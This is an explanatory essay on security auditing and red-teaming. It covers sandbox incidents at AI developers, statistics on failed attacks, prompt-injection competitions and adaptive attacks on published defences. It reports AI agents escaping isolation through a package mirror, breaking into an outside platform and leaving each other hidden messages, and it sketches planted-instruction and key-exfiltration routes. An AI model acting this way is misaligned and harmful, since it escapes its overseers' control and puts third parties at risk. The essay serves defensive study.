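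Anthropic's first review was incomplete because its automated search missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

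Finding the known incidents again was a useful test of the search. But all four came from cybersecurity exercises by the same supplier, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incident. Anthropic also ran its monitors on the known cases, and its new live monitors caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the malicious package case, because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. NIST, describing its own reviews of evaluation transcripts, recommends starting with "overzealous" automated reviewers and removing the false alarms by hand.

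### An escape through a package mirror

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review had a different cause. OpenAI was also testing how well its models could carry out attacks, in sandboxes that it meant to keep off the internet. The sandboxes could install software from an internal package mirror, as in the company's claim about its coding agent. The mirror had internet access so that it could download packages.

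OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on difficult tasks looked for solutions elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could use a mirror only to download software, but they found previously unknown flaws in it and made it relay their traffic to the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another.

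This escape was from a sandbox with no direct route to the internet, so a simple connection attempt would have failed and the auditors would have recorded a pass. Routine checks can't be expected to find unknown flaws in a mirror, but an inventory of controls would have shown that the isolation depended on the mirror, a complicated program with its own internet connection. The auditors could then have monitored where the mirror sent its requests and treated any destination other than the approved package sites as a failure. They could also have asked whether the mirror needed a live connection.

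OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The OpenAI technical report gives these dates:

- By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the mirror. Around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
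- On 5 July, after the mirror had failed under heavy use, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the route they knew about.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed. By the next day agents had found another way to the internet.
- On 19 July an alert led to the investigation that connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

The claim that these sandboxes had no internet access was therefore false by late May, and people inside OpenAI had seen evidence that it was. The people in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports this as a failure to act on several warnings. A register of security claims might have helped. If it had listed "no internet access" with an owner, the team that saw a counterexample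 in May would have known whom to tell, and the owner could have insisted on new evidence before the restart. Instead, OpenAI closed one route without establishing that there were no others.

OpenAI now says that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because small unrelated changes can open gaps within days. It plans to use automated probes that regularly test whether controls work, and AI agents that keep trying to break them. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

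In a third kind of failure, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access to download tools but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them with an OpenAI model. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, cites a law firm's warning that treating such failures as a single problem could lead organisations to the wrong remedies. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped Anthropic if its supplier had left the internet connected. OpenAI had the correct network setting but was still exposed by a flaw in the mirror.

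### Access, blind spots and disclosure

These cases show that insiders can act quickly once they look. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, identified the three incidents on the second and began notifying the affected organisations on the fifth. An outsider would probably not have had access to the transcripts by then. Insiders can also switch off a control for a negative test, question the engineer who built it and repeat a check before every run.

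People auditing their own systems are less likely to check something that everyone already believes. Because people believed the test machines were offline, Anthropic's prompts included that claim, and there was less reason to search the logs for outside connections. Anthropic had been making a large effort since April to harden its own systems, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work had not covered evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other had checked the network.

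The people who decide whether to audit a system may also have a reason not to, because if they find a problem, they may have to halt a test, delay a release or tell a customer. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involved thousands of simulations, a schedule that leaves little time to deal with a problem. Anthropic began its large review only after a competitor's disclosure. Neither fact proves that anyone avoided looking for problems. Even automated warnings need somebody willing to act on them, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

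Finally, an organisation that audits itself decides what to publish. Irregular stated that its customers' disclosures all referred to one issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both accounts could be true if several scenarios shared one faulty network setting, but Irregular doesn't say that they did, and it gives no total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. He also found nothing in Irregular's post that an outside reader could falsify.

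Anthropic has been more forthcoming, though its first account was also more favourable to the company than the evidence justified. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that claim in September because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and had since found that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The correction and the agreement to let METR investigate count in Anthropic's favour, but a customer who read only the July report would have been misled.

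### A record of every evaluation

A supplier may discover a faulty configuration months after tests have run, and a customer may ask whether its tests used that configuration. If the supplier didn't record which configuration each run used, someone has to reconstruct the answer from whatever logs remain.

A column in SC Media proposes that every evaluation leave a dated record. It would list the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the infrastructure, and where the supplier keeps the evidence. Contracts would require the supplier to notify a customer of any serious defect in an environment the customer had used, even if someone else's test revealed it. Customers could also ask which of their past runs were affected. The column points out that a contractual promise of isolation can't replace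 this record, because the record is needed when that promise turns out to be false.

The proposal takes less work than searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, but its value depends on where the supplier gets the entry for network access. If someone copies it from the design document, the record will repeat the mistake. In Irregular's case, the entry might well have been "no internet access". The entry should give the result of a connection attempt made at the start of the run, and the date on which a negative test last showed that the attempt could succeed. For the coding agent, the company could store the results of the four sandbox tests with each release, along with the agent's version and the list of hosts the proxy permitted that day.

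## Red-teaming and what a failed attack tells you

The company's four sandbox tests cover only the ways out that its own engineers thought of. To find others, it can have someone attack the system. A successful attack refutes the company's claim and shows it what to repair. If a capable team tries for weeks and fails, the result is harder to interpret, and it is the one that companies most like to show their customers.

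### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and bounties

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined target to find exploitable flaws. It goes further than a vulnerability scan, which only looks for known flaws, and is narrower than red-teaming, which tests prevention, detection and response together. A bug bounty leaves the search to outsiders. People use these names loosely, and some vendors sell a scan as a penetration test, so a customer should ask what the testers did.

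| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | List known flaws | Find as many exploitable flaws in the target as time allows | Reach one objective, such as stealing a dummy key | Hear about flaws before criminals use them |
| Scope | Every machine the scanner can reach | One named system | Any route the rules permit, including tricking staff | Products and types of flaw named in the published terms |
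| Secrecy | Administrators usually know | Defenders usually know | Only a few managers know | The offer is public, but the searchers may be anonymous |
| What it could reveal about the sandbox | An outdated proxy with a published flaw | A mirror that fetches unapproved packages | A planted instruction that leaks a key while nobody notices | A flaw in the agent that no one at the company imagined |
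| What it tends to miss | New flaws and combinations of small ones | Routes outside the target, and slow responses | Flaws the team didn't need | Systems that outsiders can't reach |

A red team that wants to measure detection needs to keep the test date secret, because defenders who know it will watch more closely than usual. Secrecy matters little to a penetration tester who only wants a list of flaws.

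A red team also has no reason to be thorough. If a helpdesk employee resets a password for a stranger over the telephone, the team may reach its objective without testing the proxy. The exercise then shows that the organisation is vulnerable but provides no evidence about the proxy.

### The stages of an engagement

Suppose the company hires a red team to attack its coding agent. Both sides first agree on an objective specific enough that they can tell whether the team reached it, such as getting a dummy access key from a developer's workspace onto a server the team controls. If the objective were only "test the sandbox", they could disagree afterwards about whether the attack had succeeded.

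They then write down which machines and people the team may target, which methods it must avoid, when it may attack, and whom to call if something breaks. This document also gives the team legal permission to attack. The company should enforce the list of permitted targets technically where it can, because the list alone won't stop an attack from reaching outsiders. Anthropic found this when its models broke into a real company that shared a name with a fictional target. A small control group of managers is told about the exercise, but the security staff are not.

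The team starts by gathering information. It might read job advertisements to learn which software the developers use, look for public repositories that their agents are likely to read, and study the documentation of the agent's current release. If it has enough money, it builds a copy of the whole setup and practises on it.

The team could hide an instruction in a proposed code change and wait for an agent to read it. The agent might then try to send the key to an outside website, then put it in a DNS lookup, then edit a hook file. If the team cannot get an agent to read its text, the control group may give the team a command line inside the sandbox. This makes good use of the team's limited time, since a real attacker could spend a year on the first step. The report has to record this help because the result now covers only the later steps.

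The red team logs the time of each action. Afterwards it compares its log with the defenders' alerts to see which actions they noticed, how quickly, and whether anyone responded. An alert that an analyst closes as harmless counts as a failure of detection even if the software worked. If the defenders catch the team early, the control group can end the exercise or let it continue quietly to test the remaining defences.

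The report should describe both the failed and the successful attacks in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. After the company repairs the flaws, the team should repeat the successful attack and then try variations, since a repair that blocks the exact name lookup from the report may still allow another kind of query.

### The Multics evaluation

The best-known early example is an attack on Multics, an operating system that allowed many people to share a large computer. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted Multics made more secure for a data centre in the Pentagon. Honeywell, the manufacturer, declined at first because it thought the system was secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then in the Air Force, set out to provide evidence that it wasn't. The Air Force published their report in 1974.

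In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) call Multics the most secure operating system the industry offered at the time. They still found flaws in it, but considered it much more important that they could subvert its protection with malicious software. They planted a trap door (a hidden way around the access checks) in the development system at MIT, then confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon in the product. They made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have armed it. Their report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when auditors at a General Motors site noticed an odd error.

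An experiment like this is a negative test of the supplier's quality control, because the attackers knew that a flaw was present and could see whether anyone detected it. Another of their trap doors opened only with a password, so that nobody would trigger it by accident. They also described a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, which would reinsert itself whenever the compiler rebuilt itself. Ken Thompson later built a compiler trap door of this kind for Unix.

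Before attacking the MIT machine, Karger and Schell debugged their programs on a duplicate elsewhere. Once inside, they erased their traces from the records of when files had changed. They complain that people usually test intrusion detectors by replaying recorded attacks, and say a more relevant test would use a well-funded professional attacker who is ready to delete the evidence.

The demonstration led Honeywell to add security features to the standard product, and in 1985 the enhanced Multics received a class B2 rating under the Orange Book. But Karger and Schell had concluded that such features were adequate only in a relatively benign environment. For use among skilled, motivated attackers, they wanted Multics rebuilt around a small core whose correctness could be verified.

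### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have turned red-teaming into a formal procedure called threat-led penetration testing. A specialist firm studies which criminals or states might attack a particular bank and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems.

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, UK regulators have used their version, CBEST, since 2014. In 2018 the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial institutions that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

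The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), written with the other UK financial regulators, covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, and passwords that employees left in spreadsheets or on open file shares. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. Some firms had not separated their development systems from production, and some did not inspect network traffic well enough to notice data leaving.

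The UK's National Cyber Security Centre mentions Scattered Spider, a criminal group that talked helpdesk employees into resetting passwords and login tokens. It also recommends listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, which supports the design of the company's proxy rule.

The results are sobering because these firms are closely supervised and have large security budgets. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concludes that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions. However, the 13 firms are not a random sample, and CBEST deliberately uses severe scenarios. The review also counts the tactics that worked but omits the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

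In the same review, the firms also assessed how well they handle threat intelligence, and on average they rated themselves above target in every area. These scores don't contradict the test results, because handling intelligence well is different from having defences that hold. But a supervisor who had seen only the scores would have had little reason to look for passwords in spreadsheets.

### The mathematics of a clean result

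Suppose the company's engineers plant a malicious instruction in a test repository and run the agent on it 300 times. The dummy key never reaches the outside server. An agent's choices vary from run to run, so the attack may still have some probability p of working, and the engineers may just have been lucky. How large could p be, given 300 failures?

If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean series becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would have a probability of only 5%:

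(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%.

This means that if p were above 1%, fewer than one such series in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%, because the probability of that also depends on how plausible the engineers thought each value of p was before the test.

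Attackers can usually try more than once, and planting an instruction in 100 repositories takes little work. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound for one attempt | Corresponding chance for an attacker with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
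| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To lower the bound on the attacker's chance of success to 1%, the testers need about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker. If both make the same number of attempts, the bound allows a 95% chance of success, because the attacker's chance of failing every time is then the 5% used to set the bound.

The figures in the last column are the worst cases reasonably consistent with the test results, not forecasts. A forecast needs a starting assumption about p. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider software that may fail at any moment at a constant rate, and an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate. After watching the software run for a time t₀ without failure, the observer should give a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) that it will run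 for a further time t without failure. If we count attempts instead of hours, 300 failed attacks give a 75% chance that the next 100 will all fail. The forecast is therefore a 25% chance of at least one success, far below the worst case of 63% but still too high for a customer with valuable keys.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with accidents. Critical systems in passenger aircraft must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

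Their formula gives even odds that a failure-free period will be followed by another of equal length. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must therefore have already seen a billion such hours, about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century.

An observer who starts out with some confidence in the software could need less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers want even odds that the software will survive a million hours and can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe it has those odds before they start. A supplier's good record doesn't justify that belief. If all n earlier products met the requirement, an observer without a prior opinion should expect the next to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 83% after four successes. Combining a good record with a long clean test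 helps, but not dramatically.

Finding and repairing faults also has diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so about twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

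A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. Strictly speaking, the company's count of failed attacks goes back to zero whenever it changes the proxy, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the attack.

### Why the bound fails against an adaptive attacker

The 3/n rule assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the attempts in the test resemble future ones. None of these assumptions holds for an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

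Suppose the 300 runs consisted of ten techniques, each repeated 30 times. If each technique either always works against the proxy or never does, the repetitions add nothing and the engineers have made only ten observations. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 1%. This assumption is quite realistic for a fixed firewall rule, which treats the same packet the same way every time.

Even ten thousand different attempts may miss the attack that works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases have to be statistically representative of operational use. Past use may be a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will do next, because they don't choose their inputs to cause a failure, but attackers look for inputs that the testers left out. Ten thousand refused web requests put an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate of similar requests. That bound doesn't apply to relaying traffic through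 a flaw in the mirror, as OpenAI's agents did, which may work every time once an attacker knows the flaw.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. An error message may reveal which rule blocked a request, and the attacker can use that to improve the next attempt. An attacker who practices on a duplicate of the target, as Karger and Schell did, can fail many times in private and then succeed on the first attempt that the defenders could have seen.

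Even a highly regarded red team can miss exploitable flaws. Böhme points out that Google has such a team, Project Zero. Yet at a hacking contest in 2024, one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Google's Chrome browser, as well as on Safari, Firefox and Edge.

A failed attack shows that a particular team, with particular knowledge and starting access, did not reach the objective in a given number of days. This is stronger evidence of security if the team would probably have succeeded had there been a way in. Its record against similar systems is some evidence of that. The company can also plant a few flaws without telling the team. If the team finds four out of five, it may have missed roughly a fifth of the real flaws too, provided the planted ones are about as hard to find. If it finds none of the planted flaws, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there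 are none.

### Estimating what testers have not found

Software testers face a similar question when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. A fuzzer can run forever, so someone has to decide when to stop. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a forest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the collection. Each input is a catch, and a species could be a path through the program's code or a particular error.

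He measures the remaining risk as the probability that the next input will reveal something new. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to that probability. In one of his examples, the fuzzer had run for a day without a crash but had found its latest new path only seconds earlier, which by itself might suggest that new paths were still common. Taking the median over the last eleven discoveries reduces the effect of such chance timing, but it generally overestimates the probability.

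He recommends the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book introduces in *When To Stop Fuzzing*. It estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of inputs. Suppose the company sends a million generated requests to its proxy, and 40 paths through the code have each occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next request takes a new path is 40 in a million, so the company should expect to send about 25,000 more requests before it finds one.

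This works because the next request should be about as likely to discover a new path as one removed at random from the million and then added back. The removed request would count as a discovery if it was the only one to take its path, and the chance of that is 40 in a million.

If there has been no crash so far, the first crash would be something new, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. In the example, that bound is about 40 in a million. The 3/n rule gives a tighter bound here, 3 in a million, if the inputs are independent. But counting species also shows the company whether its fuzzer is still reaching unfamiliar parts of the program, and a million requests without a crash are less reassuring if every hundredth one still does something new.

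Both calculations are less reliable when the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them to go further, as many fuzzers do. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note that inputs generated this way are neither independent nor drawn from a constant distribution. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a specific error goes up during the campaign, so an estimate averaged over the whole campaign may be too low. They call this problem adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it.

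Their correction is for a fuzzer that learns by known rules. A human attacker who reads the documentation and calls the helpdesk doesn't learn that way, and it is unclear what would count as one attempt.

A low estimate also doesn't rule out an attack by someone with inside knowledge. Suppose a programmer hides a trap door in the proxy that opens only for a secret 40-bit key. A random guess has about a one in a trillion chance of opening it, so a million random requests will almost certainly miss it. The estimate would be correct for random requests, but the programmer could still get in every time.

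### When the tested party sets the terms

Critics of red-teaming say it becomes theatre when the tested organisation controls the test. The organisation can exclude its weakest system from the scope, limit the test to five days, and warn its security staff. It can also ask the testers to soften the draft report, and they may agree because they want to be hired again. Customers then read that independent experts found no critical problems, and cannot tell that the experts weren't allowed to test the weakest system.

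A clean result obtained this way is poor evidence of security because an insecure system would probably have passed too. Even a serious test can be misreported. After the Multics evaluation, Honeywell issued a press release stating that all the problems had been fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. Karger and Schell say this was false. They also say Honeywell issued the release without the clearance its contract required.

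The theatre objection applies much less to attacks that succeed. If a team gets the dummy key out of the sandbox within five days and under restrictive rules, the claim is false, whatever the company's motives for commissioning the test. An organisation that wants to find its flaws can therefore learn a lot from a test it controls. The objection matters only when the organisation wants to use a clean result to convince someone else.

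Bank regulators answer the objection by taking some of the decisions away from the bank. Under CBEST, threat intelligence specialists decide which attackers and scenarios are plausible and severe. The UK regulators also urge firms to change testers between assessments and ask those that don't to explain why. Under DORA, the authorities must approve the scope, the active phase of the attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the largest banks may not use their own employees as testers. The 469 successful tactics suggest that CBEST, at least, is not designed to be easy to pass.

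The arrangement isn't fully independent, since the bank still hires and pays the testers. The public also sees very little of the results. The UK regulators publish combined findings without naming firms. This is understandable because the details would help criminals, but customers can't find out how their own bank did and have to trust that the regulator read the report and insisted on repairs. The regulators tell firms that, after implementing a fix, they should also assess whether it works and has reduced their exposure.

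No such regulator stands between the software company and its customers. A customer who receives a clean red-team report should ask to see the original scope, including anything removed later, and a summary written by the testers themselves. The customer also needs to know how many days the team had, what access it started with, whether the security staff knew about the test, and which attacks the team tried. If the contract excluded the mirror because developers needed it during working hours, the testers didn't try the way out that OpenAI's agents found.

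## Testing AI agents by attacking them

A red team trying to extract a dummy key from the company's sandbox can start by getting the coding agent to read a file that contains instructions. Unlike a text editor, which only displays the text, the agent may carry out those instructions.

For example, a developer asks the agent to summarise a software library's documentation, which includes an instruction to end every summary with the word "pineapple". If the agent's summary ends that way, the prompt injection has worked. The agent has followed an instruction from the library's author, who had no authority over it. A real attacker would ask for an access key instead of a harmless word.

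The model receives the developer's request, the company's rules and the documentation as one stream of text. Websites once had a similar problem, when visitors typed database commands into form fields. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and visitors' input to the database separately. Language models have no equally strict separation, so AI developers train them to rank instructions by source, with the company's rules above the user's requests and both above a web page. *GPT-Red*, a report from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), calls this the instruction hierarchy. The model has to apply the ranking itself, and it sometimes fails to do so.

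Commercial products have had this weakness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

Agents are also harder to test than ordinary software because their behaviour varies from run to run, so testers learn little from a single trial. And an attacker can combine text planted for the agent to read with a conventional software flaw that would be useless on its own, as US government testers did with ChatGPT Agent.

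### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online arena where people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition held there in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and written criteria for success. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on their submissions, and they could appeal to human experts.

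Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Zou and colleagues also calculate success per user session, which averages 12.7%, probably because a session can include several attempts. By that measure, attackers succeeded 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in data it read. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden instructions. A coding agent that reads other people's repositories is exposed mainly to hidden instructions.

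The organisers then replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten.

A second competition, in late 2025, covered only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a graphical screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message, which is often all a user reads. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

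For all 13 models, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. One participant contributed a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones is therefore likely to overestimate the model's security.

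Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a few participants disproportionately influenced the results, so a skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average.

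Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model that the developer Reflection entered, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents in production software, which should be closer to what customers use than simulated tools are.

### Published defences and adaptive attackers

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection, and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. The usual evidence for a defence is that it stops a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

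The researchers used four methods of attack. The first used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. In the second, another model proposed attacks and learned from their scores. The third used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

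| Approach | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions about which text to trust or what to refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
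| Use a hidden test that manipulated text should fail | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. In the same setting, the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The 2% figure covers a fixed list of existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence has no reason to stick to that list.

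Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of detectors, let them see the detector's confidence scores. A petty criminal might have neither advantage. The results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they don't measure the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests used different tasks.

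On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, 100%. Although this compares one program with many people, it suggested that testers still needed human attackers. Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, a model built only to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. They trained it against models that were themselves being trained to resist it. On scenarios from the late 2025 competition, it found working attacks in more cases than the human participants had.

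### Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's team got early access to learn how the product was built and later attacked the released version.

The team found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which is prompt injection used to take over what an agent does. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The complete attack worked about half of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one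 business day.

CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers first dismissed the flaws, while OpenAI says CAISI did. Either way, they reached the wrong conclusion because they judged each flaw separately. A tester who looked only at the software would have reported the two flaws as harmless, while one who measured only how often the model obeyed planted text might not have known that a hijacked agent could give an attacker access to the user's accounts.

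NIST confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI on security problems, but the details here come from OpenAI, which doesn't say how many trials the 50% figure is based on.

### Different evidence for different layers

In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing framework from the Chinese technology company Tencent. They divide an agent system into four layers and argue that each needs its own test, because showing that a flaw exists takes different evidence in each layer. The last column below shows how this applies to the company's coding agent.

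| Layer | Test | Evidence of a flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Compare the software with over 1,400 rules about known flaws | A known signature | The proxy is a release with a published flaw |
| Protocols and tools | Have a model read source code and tool descriptions | A weakness in the code or the description | A connector runs text from a file as a command |
| Agent behaviour | Have a model converse with the running agent over several turns | A forbidden action or disclosure | The agent reveals a dummy key |
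| Model | Disguise harmful requests in many ways and have another model judge the answers | A success rate | The model complies with 2% of the requests |

A fixed rule is the right way to find an outdated proxy, because it gives the same result every time and raises almost no false alarms for the flaws it covers. But nobody can write a rule that determines whether a model will follow the instructions in a paragraph, so testers have to run the model many times and judge what it does.

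The scanner that reads source code is itself an AI system, so a malicious connector could contain instructions aimed at it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat everything the scanner reads as untrusted. A company that uses such a scanner should include it in its threat model.

Testing layer by layer can miss attacks like CAISI's, which depended on a combination of software flaws and model behaviour. Each layer might get an acceptable report even though the whole system is easy to break into. The company also needs some tests in which an attacker starts with a planted file and tries to reach the key.

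### Who decides whether an attack worked

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, built a system for attacks of this kind from two AI agents and a separate checking program. The first agent reads the target's source code and lists ways outside data might reach a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file. The second tries them on an isolated copy of the running system. It may inspect the code, but it can attack only through the interface the task allows, and it revises its attack after each failure. The checking program then inspects the target and decides whether the specified harm occurred. It is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on the same evidence.

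This division keeps the attacking agent from judging whether its own attack worked. An agent may report success because a command returned no error, even though the command had no effect. It may also cheat by changing the target directly, which a real attacker couldn't do. Wallace and colleagues had to guard against this kind of cheating when they trained GPT-Red, so they gave no reward for invalid attacks.

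Using another AI model as the judge only partly solves the problem, because these judges make mistakes and an attack can fool them too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all of their successful attacks by hand. In the late 2025 competition, ordinary programs checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI judge assessed whether the final message concealed it, which is hard to reduce to a rule. For the coding agent, the best evidence of a leak is the dummy key in the log of the company's outside server. The agent's own account is much weaker evidence, and one misled Anthropic's monitor in the malicious package case.

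A deterministic checker can still be wrong about security, because it checks only for the outcome somebody specified. If it reads only the web server's log, it will miss a key leaked through a DNS lookup. Deliberately leaking a dummy key through each route would reveal such gaps.

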